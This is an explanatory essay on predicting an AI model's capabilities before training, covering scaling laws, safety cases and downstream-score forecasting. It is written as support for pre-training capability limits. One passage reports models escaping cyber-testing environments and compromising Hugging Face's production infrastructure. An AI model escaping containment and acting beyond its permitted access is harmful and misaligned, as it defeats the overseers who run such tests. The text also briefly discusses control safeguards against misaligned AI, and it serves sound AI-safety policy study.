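# Predicting an AI model's capabilities before training, as evidence that it will stay below a stated limit

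## What a developer claims when it sets a capability limit before training

An advance bound claim is a developer's statement, before training an AI system, that the system will stay below a named level of capability under stated conditions. For example, a developer might claim that its next language model will be unable to break into a well-defended computer network without human help. Some proposals for restricting AI would require developers to support such a claim with evidence before training a large system. Because the system does not exist yet, the evidence has to come from smaller or earlier models.

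### How developers make a large model

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, the model receives text cut into short pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. To predict the next line of a chemistry textbook or a computer program, the model has to learn a good deal about chemistry and programming, without anyone writing that knowledge in by hand.

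The loss is the average error of these predictions on text that the model has not seen. For n tokens it is

L = −(1/n) Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact followed. A model that gives the right token a probability of 1/8 every time has a loss of ln 8, or about 2.08. Lower is better.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. As a rule of thumb, it is about six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁵ FLOP. When researchers train a series of small models of increasing size, the loss tends to fall along a smooth curve. A formula fitted to that curve is called a scaling law.

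In the next stage, post-training, the developer trains the model further on examples of good answers and by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, and a person or a program rewards the attempts that succeed. Post-training gets the model to follow instructions rather than only predict text, and it can greatly improve the model's skill at tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics and coding. Finally, the developer places the model inside other software, which may let it search the web, run code, keep notes or work for hours on one problem.

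Developers measure what a trained model can do with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers call these downstream tasks, meaning things people want done, as opposed to predicting text. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which some duty or prohibition begins. Company safety policies rely on such thresholds. The talk *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* described the core of these policies as a question to the developer about which specific dangerous capabilities a model might show and how proficient it might be in them.

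### Where the demand for advance claims comes from

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence (AI that surpasses people across a general range of tasks), published a plan called *A Narrow Path* in 2024. The plan sets out policies meant to keep anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. One of its conditions is that nobody builds an "unbounded" AI.

Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder and director, explained the term in the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. He said that bridge builders can calculate in advance how many cars a bridge will carry before it collapses, but AI developers learn what a model can do only after the training run, and may still be finding new abilities a year later. He wanted developers to be able to state what a system will and will not be able to do under given conditions.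 He thought this was easy for some systems. A network trained only on cancer scans will not hack other computers, and AlphaFold predicts protein structures and does nothing else.

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a policy brief with British, American and general versions, turns the idea into a prohibition for a national regulator to enforce. The wording is clearest in ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), a submission to the White House: nobody should develop or deploy an AI system "unless a robust safety case can be made regarding their capabilities of concern". (In the American brief a stray negative reverses the rule. Read literally, ControlAI there forbids a system unless a safety case *cannot* be made.)

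A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) described what one might look like for advanced AI and sorted the possible arguments into four kinds. An inability argument, which they call "total inability to cause a catastrophe", is that the system cannot do the harmful thing. A control argument is that safeguards are strong enough to stop the system even if it could.

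ControlAI's documents don't clearly separate arguments that an AI will lack a capability from arguments that it won't use one. The general version of ControlAI's brief describes a safety case as "robust arguments for why the AI won’t use the capabilities of concern". *The Direct Institutional Plan*, a ControlAI campaign page, likewise calls for companies to show that an AI will not use forbidden capabilities, and it requires this before they run the AI rather than before they train it. A model that could design a pathogen but reliably declined to would meet this standard, even though it would violate a claim made before training that the model would lack that capability. The distinction matters because measurements on small models may help predict what a larger model can do, but are much less useful for predicting what it will choose to do.

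The briefs also don't specify how good the safety case has to be. A developer would need a licence for any training run above 10²⁵ FLOP. ControlAI would require the application to include risk mitigation plans and shutdown procedures, but it doesn't list a capability forecast. A board inside the regulator would set the thresholds later.

*Bounded AI might be viable*, a post Mateusz wrote at the research group Convergence Analysis, gives a more workable definition. An AI is unbounded if nobody can justify upper bounds on its capabilities that would rule out catastrophe. A bounded AI can have large effects, but only within a chosen domain, and its effects are constrained even there. Under this definition, whether a model is bounded depends partly on what people know, so an unbounded model could become bounded without changing if someone found a better way to measure it.

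Mateusz thought limiting a model's capabilities was technically feasible, in part because the models of early 2025 were so uneven. OpenAI's o1 competently answered PhD-level questions but could not play tic-tac-toe optimally. This unevenness gives some hope that developers could build a lopsided system on purpose, but it is weak evidence that a model will stay below a stated limit, because a gap in one model is a poor predictor of the same gap in its successor.

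One reader, commenting on the summary of ControlAI's plan, objected to its ban on AIs improving other AIs, which he expected to be either too unpopular to implement or too weak to be useful. The authors replied that the ban covers only "found systems", meaning AI that developers produce by mathematical optimisation rather than write by hand. The reader answered that this covers nearly every useful AI system, including ChatGPT. He didn't object to the plan's other conditions, but his answer also applies to the clause on unbounded AI, because Miotti's worry about found systems is that nobody can tell in advance where their abilities stop. If the reader is right, the clause prohibits every large language model until somebody learns to set bounds on what one can do.

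Gus Docker, the podcast's host, suggested to Miotti that "unbounded" amounts to "general". Miotti disagreed. He thought it possible in principle to bound a general system, though perhaps not a full superintelligence. He said nobody had done it yet. A developer might guarantee, for example, that its model had never trained on chemical data and had not worked out the chemistry from the rest of its text. It can search its data for chemistry, but the second claim is harder to support. Showing what a model has not inferred requires a theory of what models infer, and Miotti told Docker that no such science exists yet.

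By September 2026 the demand had reached draft legislation. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on bills in the United States and Britain. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the British bill, which ControlAI drafted, would prohibit the development of any AI system capable of seriously damaging national security by neutralising or circumventing the authorities. The Office of Senator Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* also uses a definition based on what a system can do. A ban of this form requires developers to predict a system's capabilities, even if the text doesn't mention prediction, because they have to know before a training run whether the run is lawful.

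Some people at AI companies doubt that sufficiently strong arguments are available. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog recommends a set of overlapping, imperfect safeguards ("bumpers") against misaligned behaviour. It concedes that this approach largely gives up on highly confident, principled arguments for safety, but defends it as the best option available if progress stays as fast as its author expects.

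### Why before training, and what later tests can replace

Testing a model after training, the obvious alternative, comes too late for some purposes. A company that has already paid for the training run has an incentive to interpret an ambiguous result favorably, and once the finished parameters exist, someone can steal them. The tests can also cause damage. According to Mondaq, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that a combination of its models had escaped the environments where it was testing their cyber capabilities and had compromised the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

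Testing a finished model removes one large source of error, because anyone with access can measure its loss and benchmark scores instead of extrapolating them from smaller models. A developer can get part of this benefit earlier by pausing the run at intervals to test the unfinished model. It seems sensible to use an advance claim to decide whether a run may start, and tests to decide whether it may continue.

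Tests do not supply the upper limit, however. A successful test proves an ability, provided that the model had not seen the answers in training. A failed test does not prove that the ability is absent. The reason is a matter of logic. Write s(e) for the score that a model reaches under a method of use e, meaning some combination of prompt, tools, extra training and computing time. What the model can do under a set E of permitted methods is the best of these scores:

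S = max s(e), over all e in E

An evaluator who tries ten methods learns the best result among those ten. The true S is at least that high, and may be higher if a method nobody thought of works better. One success is enough to show that S reaches a threshold, but a claim that S stays below the threshold applies to every method in E, including the untried ones.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that because evaluations give lower bounds on capability, security measures have to guard against more than what the evaluators saw. Evaluations can also miss rare successes, because an evaluation is a finite set of questions together with a random sample of the model's answers, as described in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024), a programme document from the British government's research funding agency. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task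 once in 1,000 attempts, an evaluator who makes 100 attempts will see no success about 90% of the time, while a criminal who makes 10,000 attempts will very probably see several. A developer that keeps adjusting its models until they pass the same tests will also put selection pressure on the tests and undermine them, as the post from Anthropic warns.

### The parts of a claim that a reviewer can check

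An invented example shows what is missing from most statements about future models. Here is a vague claim:

> Our next model will not have dangerous cyber capabilities.

No result could refute this, because its maker can always say afterwards that what the model did was not really dangerous. A precise version might run as follows:

> The planned model will be unable to break into a defended company network without human help, as measured by its solving fewer than 20 of 100 unpublished intrusion exercises. The developer will use at most 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pretraining and 10²⁵ FLOP for post-training, on the data listed in an annex. An outside team of five specialists will have 60 days to raise the score. They may use any prompts and tools, fine-tune the model, and spend up to $1,000 on computing time for each attempt. The developer estimates at most a 2% probability that the score will reach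 20. The claim lapses twelve months after training ends, or earlier if anyone trains the model further.

The capability is the break-in, the measure is the set of exercises, and the threshold is a score of 20. A reviewer should ask why the threshold is 20 and not 50. The developer needs a separate argument that a system which solves fewer than 20 exercises cannot carry out a real break-in. Without that argument the threshold is arbitrary, even if there is strong evidence that the system will score below it. The exercises also have to be the right difficulty. If they are much harder than a real break-in, a system could score zero and still be dangerous.

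The sentences about the outside team define the set E by specifying the elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and computing time used to get a model's best performance. A developer that leaves this part out can keep its claim true by testing the bare model with a single prompt. Mateusz distinguishes a model's properties from those of the "joint system" around it, because software that lets the model act can widen its abilities, monitoring can narrow them, and the effects that matter come from the whole system. The permitted effort should therefore resemble what a capable customer or attacker could apply, since a claim that assumes far less may be true but useless to a regulator.

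A reviewer can use a stated probability of error to judge how far to rely on the claim. How small that probability should be depends on the potential harm and on what other protections are in place. Mateusz argues that the less certain people are that a system won't have dangerous effects, the stronger the assurance they should want that they can interrupt it.

The claim's period of validity is easy to forget, but it matters because people keep finding better ways to use a model long after its release. A limit that holds on the day of the test may fail a year later even if the model hasn't changed. When the claim expires, a developer that has kept the model on its own servers can test it again or withdraw it. If the developer has published the parameters for anyone to download, neither step would be effective, so its claim would have to cover every method that anyone will ever devise.

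### A best estimate and an upper limit

An advance bound claim requires an upper prediction limit, a value u that the result S should exceed with at most a small stated probability α (P(S > u) ≤ α). The claim is sound if u is below the threshold. Forecasts of AI progress usually give a best estimate instead, which the result is about as likely to exceed as to fall short of.

In the invented example, suppose the developer predicts from its smaller models a score of 10 out of 100, half the threshold of 20, and that the forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. The chance that the score reaches 20 is then about 2.3%, so the developer has narrowly failed to support its figure of 2%. If the standard deviation is really 8 points, the chance rises to about 11%, even though the best estimate is unchanged.

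So the upper limit depends on the spread of the errors, and especially on how often large errors occur. A dozen small models may be enough to fit a line, but they give very little information about how often such a line misses badly, because bad misses are rare and a dozen models may include none. The bell curve was also an assumption, and if an ability can appear suddenly at some scale, large errors will be more common than one would estimate from the small models.

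The errors also tend to run in one direction, so they are less likely to cancel out. Most of what a forecaster overlooks about elicitation raises the score, because users keep the methods that work and drop the rest. Miotti gave two examples on the Future of Life Institute Podcast. The switch to the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, a better recipe for dividing compute between model size and data, greatly improved performance for the same amount of compute. OpenAI's o1 improved its answers by computing for longer after each question, which adds almost nothing to a count of training compute. A limit based on the older recipe, or on quick answers, would have been too low.

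### From the loss of small models to harm in the world

A developer that uses results from small models to argue that a larger model will stay below a real-world limit has to make several inferences in a row, and the argument holds only if all of them do. If there are five, and each independently has a 95% chance of holding, the whole argument has about a 77% chance of holding.

1. From the loss of small models to the loss of the planned one. The developer assumes that a scaling law continues beyond the range in which anyone has measured it.
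2. From loss to a benchmark score. The loss is an average over all kinds of text, and a model can improve on that average without a matching improvement on intrusion exercises, or with a much larger one. Miotti's complaint about scaling laws belongs here: people who know them well could still not tell him at what scale a model would write code at a given human level.
3. From the score after pretraining to the score after post-training, with tools and ample computing time. The small models are informative on this point only if the developer gave them comparable treatment.
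4. From the best score that evaluators reach to the best that anyone could reach with the permitted means before the claim expires. This is the step from some methods to all methods, and a finished model does not make it any shorter.
5. From the benchmark to the world. If a system answers 60% of the cybersecurity questions in a standard test set correctly, it will probably do about as well on other questions from the same set, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* points out. An intruder does not draw tasks from a test set. Real conditions may leave room for approaches that the evaluators never tried, and performance there may be significantly higher than in any controlled test.

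## Predicting the training loss of a larger model

The most successful forecasts about large models have been of their loss. By fitting a curve to the losses of small models, researchers have predicted, to within a fraction of a percent, the loss of a model trained with 300 times as much compute. Researchers have also used this procedure to make confident predictions that were wrong. A reviewer needs to tell a sound fit from a careless or lucky one, because an error in the predicted loss carries over to anything the developer infers from it.

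### The procedure

To forecast the loss of a planned model from a scaling law, a developer would proceed roughly like this:

1. It fixes a recipe, meaning the mix of training data, the architecture (the layout of the network) and a rule for setting everything else at each size.
2. It trains a "ladder" of small models that differ in size and in how much data they receive.
3. It tunes each model. A training run has settings called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters) and the batch size (how much text the program processes before each update). The developer tries many combinations at each size and keeps the best result.
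4. It measures every model's loss on the same unseen text.
5. It fits a curve to all the models except the largest.
6. It checks the curve against the largest models, which it held out for this purpose.
7. If the curve predicts them well, the developer refits it with all the models included and extends it to the compute of the planned run.

*Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) describes the standard fitting method. A program starts from a grid of guesses at the curve's parameters, adjusts each guess until the mismatch with the data stops shrinking, and returns the curve with the smallest mismatch. It compares the logarithms of the predicted and observed losses, and limits the weight of large misses so that one bad run can't dominate the fit.

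### From model size and data to compute

The most widely used formula is one that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind popularised in 2022:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The term A/N^a is the extra loss from the model being too small, and B/D^b is the extra loss from too little data. A and B set the size of these terms, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. E is the irreducible loss, which is the loss the formula gives for an infinitely large model with infinite data. It is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. For example, no model can be sure which word comes after "My favourite colour is". Researchers estimate E together with A, B, a and b when they fit the formula, rather than measuring it directly.

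Compute enters through the rule of thumb C ≈ 6ND. For a fixed C, a larger model leaves room for less data. Substituting D = C/(6N) and setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives the best compromise:

a·A/N^a = b·B/D^b

At this point, a slightly larger model would gain exactly as much as the matching cut in data would lose. Solving for N and D gives

N ∝ C^(b/(a+b)) and D ∝ C^(a/(a+b))

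When these go back into the original formula, both of its shrinking terms turn out to be proportional to the same power of C, so that

L(C) = E + K × C^(−c), with c = ab/(a+b)

where K is a constant. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, give the Chinchilla exponents as 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data, which makes c about 0.15. Ten times more compute then removes about 30% of the loss above E. The short formula holds only if the developer divides its compute in the best way. A developer that trains a smaller model on extra data, to make it cheaper to run, has to use the formula with both N and D.

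Here is an invented curve:

L(C) = 1.7 + 1.2 × (C/10²¹)^(−0.15)

It gives a loss of 2.90 at 10²¹ FLOP, about 2.30 at 10²³, 2.13 at 10²⁴ and 1.91 at 10²⁶. The first hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.60, but the next thousandfold increase lowers it by only 0.39.

On a graph with logarithmic axes, the loss above E falls along a straight line, but the loss itself flattens out. A straight line through the invented losses at 10²¹ and 10²³ gives 1.63 at 10²⁶, which is below the irreducible loss of 1.7. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) found the same problem with real models. When fitted to small models from Pythia, a public family of language models, a power law without E predicted a loss 0.50 too low for the 12-billion-parameter model. Adding E cut the average error on the held-out models from 22% to 6% in one version of the family and to 10% in another. *ScAn-Bench* (2026),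 a comparison of fitting methods, likewise found that the five-parameter formula consistently predicted loss better than a plain power law.

When a developer claims in advance that a model will stay below a stated limit, forecasting too high a loss is the dangerous error, because the model will then be more capable than the developer expected. A forecast that is too low errs on the safe side.

### Why the two best-known scaling laws disagreed

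In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues reported that loss follows a power law in model size (N), data (D) and compute (C), with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. They advised developers to train very large models on a fairly modest amount of data. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), their rule was N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27, and it led to large models such as GPT-3. Under this rule, a thousandfold increase in compute means a model about 155 times larger but only about 6.5 times as much data.

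Hoffmann and colleagues concluded in 2022 that model size and data should grow at about the same rate, which means roughly 32 times more of each for the same thousandfold increase in compute. They trained Chinchilla according to this rule, and it outperformed larger models that had used a similar amount of compute. This showed that their rule worked better than the earlier one, but it didn't explain why two careful groups had fitted such different laws.

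Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, found the cause with more than 900 training runs on models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. They reproduced the older setup, then corrected it one piece at a time, measuring the exponent that relates the best model size to compute. On the RefinedWeb collection of web text, the reproduced setup gave an exponent of 0.84, close to the 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues had found before adjusting for batch size, which lowered their figure to 0.73.

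Kaplan and colleagues had left out the computation in the network's last layer, which was roughly 10% of the total in the larger models but roughly 90% in the smallest. Including it lowered the exponent to 0.71. Developers usually raise the learning rate gradually at the start of a run, and Kaplan and colleagues had used the same long warmup for every model size, so small models reached their best training length before the warmup ended. Shortening it for smaller models lowered the exponent to 0.60. Tuning the batch size, the learning rate and one further optimiser setting for each size then lowered it to 0.50, in agreement with Hoffmann and colleagues. Hoffmann and colleagues had attributed the higher exponent to the older runs' failure to lower the learning rate properly towards the end. Porian and colleagues found that correcting this moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and their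 final setup didn't lower the learning rate at all.

A close fit is poor evidence that the small models were properly trained. In the imitation of the older setup, which gave the wrong law, a straight line accounted for 99.9% of the variation in the estimates of the best model size, compared with 99.7% after all the corrections. The mistakes were worst for small models and shrank steadily with size, so they changed the slope of the line without scattering the points around it.

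The two groups also reported different exponents for loss against compute, 0.057 in the older work and 0.155 to 0.178 for Chinchilla. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that the older figure leaves out the compute associated with the embedding, the part of the network that turns tokens into numbers, while the newer one includes it. The exponent also depends on whether the fitted formula includes E. The invented curve has a true exponent of 0.15, but the straight line through two of its points, which leaves out E, has an exponent of 0.05. Two published exponents are comparable only if both groups counted compute the same way and fitted the same formula.

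### Forecasts that held, and some that were too high

The best public test comes from Marin, a project that trains language models in the open. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, a page documenting one model in its Delphi ladder, reports that the team registered a forecast of the largest Delphi model's final loss before training it. That model has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens using 10²³ FLOP. The forecast came within 0.2% of the actual loss and used 300 times less compute than the training run. OpenAI reported a similar success with GPT-4 in 2023, but outsiders can check Marin's result because Marin released the models and the data behind its graphs.

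The method also works outside language. *Predict before you train* (2026) applied it to models of particle-physics data, using runs of at most 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to predict the loss of five larger ones. The largest of the five used 113 times as much compute as the largest run in the fit, and the worst error was 0.66%. The fit did not determine the irreducible loss precisely, but this matters less when extrapolating over two orders of magnitude of compute than over four or five.

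Percentages make these errors look smaller than they are, because E accounts for most of a large model's loss. On the invented curve, a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP whose loss is 1% below the forecast has the loss that the developer would have expected from almost twice the compute. At 10²³ FLOP, an error of 0.2% corresponds to only about 5% more compute, so Delphi's forecast was good by this measure too.

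Other forecasts have been too high. Percy Liang's May 2026 post *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* reports that the team preregistered a predicted loss of 2.252 for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters on each token. The finished model's loss was lower. That helps someone who wants a capable model, but a developer that had promised a regulator a loss of at least 2.252 would have broken its promise. In *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* (2026), the Chinchilla formula, used as a baseline, also predicted too high a loss at the largest held-out size, about 1.07 billion parameters. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions get worse as the gap in compute widens. The formula was meant for choosing between model size and data, which requires less accuracy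 about the loss itself.

### How errors in small models grow

Small models take little compute to train, so Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, tested how small the models in the ladder can be. They fitted the formula to models of 4 million to 34 million parameters, used models of 67 million to 134 million to refine the method, and kept a size of 268 million for the final test. At each size they drew combinations of hyperparameters at random and kept the best result. With 4 combinations per size no law was visible, and with 16 the results were still too noisy to estimate one. With 64 the law appeared but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it was accurate.

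Small models need this much tuning because good settings are rarer for them. Only 7.9% of the random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries would all fall outside that range about 72% of the time for the smaller model and 27% of the time for the larger. Thorough tuning of small models still takes little compute compared with training a large one. If data grows in proportion to model size, one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million.

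Even well-tuned small models did not allow reliable predictions of loss at much larger sizes. Lourie and colleagues made several independent fits, each to a new sample of 128 runs of models with 4 million to 34 million parameters. The fits agreed near the data but diverged at larger sizes, because each gave a different estimate of the irreducible loss, E. Small models' losses are so far above E that they contain little information about its value. A slightly lower E with a slightly smaller exponent produces nearly the same losses at these sizes.

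The invented curve shows how much this can matter. Suppose a developer trains models at 10¹⁹, 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOP and wants to predict the loss at 10²⁶. The table compares the original curve with a rival that has E = 1.5, and with a curve fitted after bad tuning raised the smallest model's loss by 0.10.

| Compute (FLOP) | Original curve, E = 1.7 | Rival curve, E = 1.5 | Smallest model badly tuned, E = 2.1 |
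|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 4.09 | 4.09 | 4.19 |
| 10²⁰ | 3.40 | 3.41 | 3.40 |
| 10²¹ | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.90 |
| 10²³ | 2.30 | 2.26 | 2.40 |
| 10²⁴ | 2.13 | 2.05 | 2.29 |
| 10²⁶ | 1.91 | 1.80 | 2.17 |

Within the ladder, the original and rival curves differ by at most 0.3%, which random variation between runs could hide. At 10²⁶, their predicted losses differ by 0.11, and on the original curve, reaching the rival's loss would take about 160 times more compute. If the rival is correct, a developer that relied on the original has seriously underestimated its model.

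The badly tuned model makes the forecast worse. Its inflated loss makes the curve look steeper at the start and flatter afterwards, which raises the estimate of E and increases the forecast loss at 10²⁶ from 1.91 to 2.17. This error is dangerous because it makes the larger model look less capable than it would be. A developer that wanted permission for a run could produce the error on purpose by tuning its smallest models less than the others. A reviewer should therefore ask for the full record of tuning runs at each size as well as the best results.

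Mlodozeniec and Frei found the same ambiguity in four real ladders from published work. For each ladder, they searched for curves that fit at least as well as the one the standard method returned, and extended them to 300 times the largest compute in the data. The compute needed to reach a given loss differed between curves by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the ladder. Some of this difference arose because the standard method had not found the best curve. But in a synthetic example, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of about 75.

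They also offer an algorithm that finds the highest and lowest loss predicted by any curve within a chosen tolerance of the best fit. An advance bound claim should use the lowest. It is not an upper prediction limit like the one in the invented cyber claim, because the tolerance is not a probability. The range also covers only curves that follow one formula. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula that combines features of the two older laws. Under this formula, the best ratio of tokens to parameters moves away from Chinchilla's as compute grows, and the two ratios differ 100-fold at the largest scales.

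The choice of small models can add to the ambiguity. Many groups train all their small models with the same number of tokens per parameter. Kricheli and colleagues show that the formula's two shrinking terms then fall at almost the same rate, so the fit cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of data. This matters most when the developer later trains the large model at a different ratio.

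### What must stay fixed, and how a failed fit shows itself

A fitted curve describes one recipe. Its settings may change with size, but only according to a rule the developer fixed beforehand. Marin's recipe, for example, lowers the learning rate by a set formula as the amount of data grows.

A change of data or architecture requires a new ladder. Changing the data changes the curve, including E, because some kinds of text are easier to predict than others. Losses per token can't be compared between models that cut text into tokens differently, so Lourie and colleagues measured loss per character. A large model that sees the same limited text many times can also start to memorise it, and its loss on new text can rise, whereas the standard formula only allows the loss to fall as the model grows.

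Most changes to a training recipe improve it, so a forecast made before the change tends to overestimate the loss. If an improvement makes training three times as efficient, the invented curve's forecast for 10²⁴ FLOP drops from 2.13 to 2.06. The developer should therefore name the recipe in its claim and make a new forecast if the recipe changes.

If no smooth curve appears at all, Lourie and colleagues would suspect the hyperparameters, the model or a programming mistake. To find less obvious failures, *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) recommends holding out some model sizes and repeating runs with different random seeds, then checking whether the remaining errors follow a trend. If the larger models' losses fall further and further below the curve, its slope or its estimate of E is wrong, and the forecast for the planned model will probably be too high.

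A reviewer can also refit the forecast without the largest of the small models and see how much it changes. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, a web page on a follow-up to Delphi, has a slider that does this. Its predictions for held-out runs get worse without the largest fitted run, and the fit breaks down as more of the largest runs are removed. A developer whose forecast depends this heavily on one or two runs should repeat those runs before relying on the forecast.

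These checks can only find problems within the range of the ladder. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls a scaling law a local empirical model, because different ranges can have different slopes, and no theorem rules out a bend just beyond the largest model in the ladder. A developer can reduce this risk by extrapolating less. Training one more model at a tenth of the planned compute would add about 10% to the compute used, and the developer would then have to extrapolate over only one order of magnitude.

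## Converting a predicted loss into a predicted task score

A developer that has forecast its planned model's loss must still predict what the model will be able to do. A limit such as "fewer than 20 of 100 intrusion exercises" applies to a score on a downstream task, and there is no theory for calculating how many exercises a model with a loss of 1.91 will solve. Researchers therefore measure the scores of small models, fit a curve relating loss to score, and extend it to the large model. The best of these forecasts miss by about two percentage points on average, but most of them involve short extrapolations and fairly easy benchmarks, and some miss by more than ten points.

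### Two-step prediction

A common method is to predict the planned model's loss from its compute, and then predict its score from that loss. The loss used is often the task loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer to a benchmark question. The task loss falls with compute in much the same way as the loss on general text.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, describe how Meta used this method for Llama 3 in 2024. Meta fitted one curve from training compute to task loss, and a second, S-shaped curve from task loss to accuracy on multiple-choice tests. In the same year, Bhagia and colleagues published a recipe for getting both curves from a "ladder" of small models. The inputs are each small model's compute, task loss and accuracy, and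 the output is a predicted accuracy for the planned model. A usual formula for the second curve is

accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

where L is the loss, b is the score from guessing and b + a is the highest score the curve allows. L₀ is the loss at which a model is halfway between the two, and k sets how steeply the score rises there.

To see the two steps together, take the earlier invented loss curve, whose irreducible loss is 1.7, and an invented test with four answers per question, for which b = 0.25, a = 0.70, k = 8 and L₀ = 2.1. (For simplicity, the example uses one loss for both steps.)

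| Compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 2.90 | 25% |
| 10²³ | 2.30 | 37% |
| 10²⁴ | 2.13 | 56% |
| 10²⁶ | 1.91 | 82% |

The loss falls more and more slowly, but the score barely moves at first and then climbs quickly. In the steep part, an error of 1% in the loss shifts the predicted score by about 3 points. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the badly tuned ladder gives a loss forecast of 2.17 instead of 1.91, so the developer would predict a score of 50% for a model that will reach 82%.

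The second step is ambiguous even if the loss forecast is perfect. Suppose the largest small model used 10²³ FLOP and scored 37%. An alternative S-curve with a ceiling of 60% instead of 95% (k = 8.9, L₀ = 2.22) stays within 0.3 points of the original at every loss the small models reached. On a test with 1,000 questions, chance alone moves a score by more than that. But at 10²⁶ FLOP, the alternative predicts 58% and the original predicts 82%. Scores from the bottom of an S-curve contain almost no information about its top, so a developer arguing for a limit should assume the highest ceiling consistent with its data.

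Krajewski and colleagues fitted the method to their own training runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute. The average error was 4.7 points with an S-curve as the second step and 4.4 points with a straight line. They point out that the ladder recipe works only where an evaluator can look up the probability of a known correct answer. For a task such as writing a program that passes its tests, it isn't obvious which loss to use. An intrusion exercise has the same problem, because there are many ways to break into a network.

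### Why a score is harder to predict than a loss

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced the trouble to the arithmetic of multiple-choice scoring. An evaluator gets from task loss to accuracy like this:

1. Start with the task loss, the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct answer.
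2. Undo the logarithm to recover the probability itself. This is the model's probability for that text among all the texts it could have produced, so it may be small.
3. Divide it by the total probability of the answers on offer, which gives the correct answer's share.
4. Award a point if the correct answer has the largest share, and nothing otherwise.

The first two quantities depend only on the correct answer, while the last two also depend on the wrong answers. Suppose, for example, that the question is "Which gas do plants take in to make sugar?"

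| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "carbon dioxide" (correct) | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Probability of "oxygen" | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Probability of the other two answers together | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Task loss | 3.22 | 2.53 | 1.61 |
| Correct answer's share | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| Points | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The task loss improves steadily, but the model goes from right to wrong and back to right. This is because the medium model has learned that oxygen is connected with plants before learning whether they take it in or give it off. Nobody could have predicted the lost point from the task loss alone. In a starker example from Schaeffer and colleagues, a model gives the correct one of four answers a probability of 0.4. It gets the point if the remaining 0.6 is spread evenly over the wrong answers, but misses it if one wrong answer has all 0.6.

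They measured how much this matters with five families of models and twelve benchmarks. For every question, they calculated the correlation between the models' results and their training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the result was measured as the log-probability of the correct answer. Undoing the logarithm didn't change rank correlations, because it leaves the models in the same order. When the result was measured as the correct answer's share, only about 40% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75, and the proportion was lower still for accuracy. The same ordering appeared in more than 80% of the combinations of benchmark, model family and statistic that they checked.

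Switching to the Brier score didn't solve the problem. It gives partial credit based on the probabilities instead of scoring each answer as right or wrong, but it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers, and it correlated with compute no better than the shares did.

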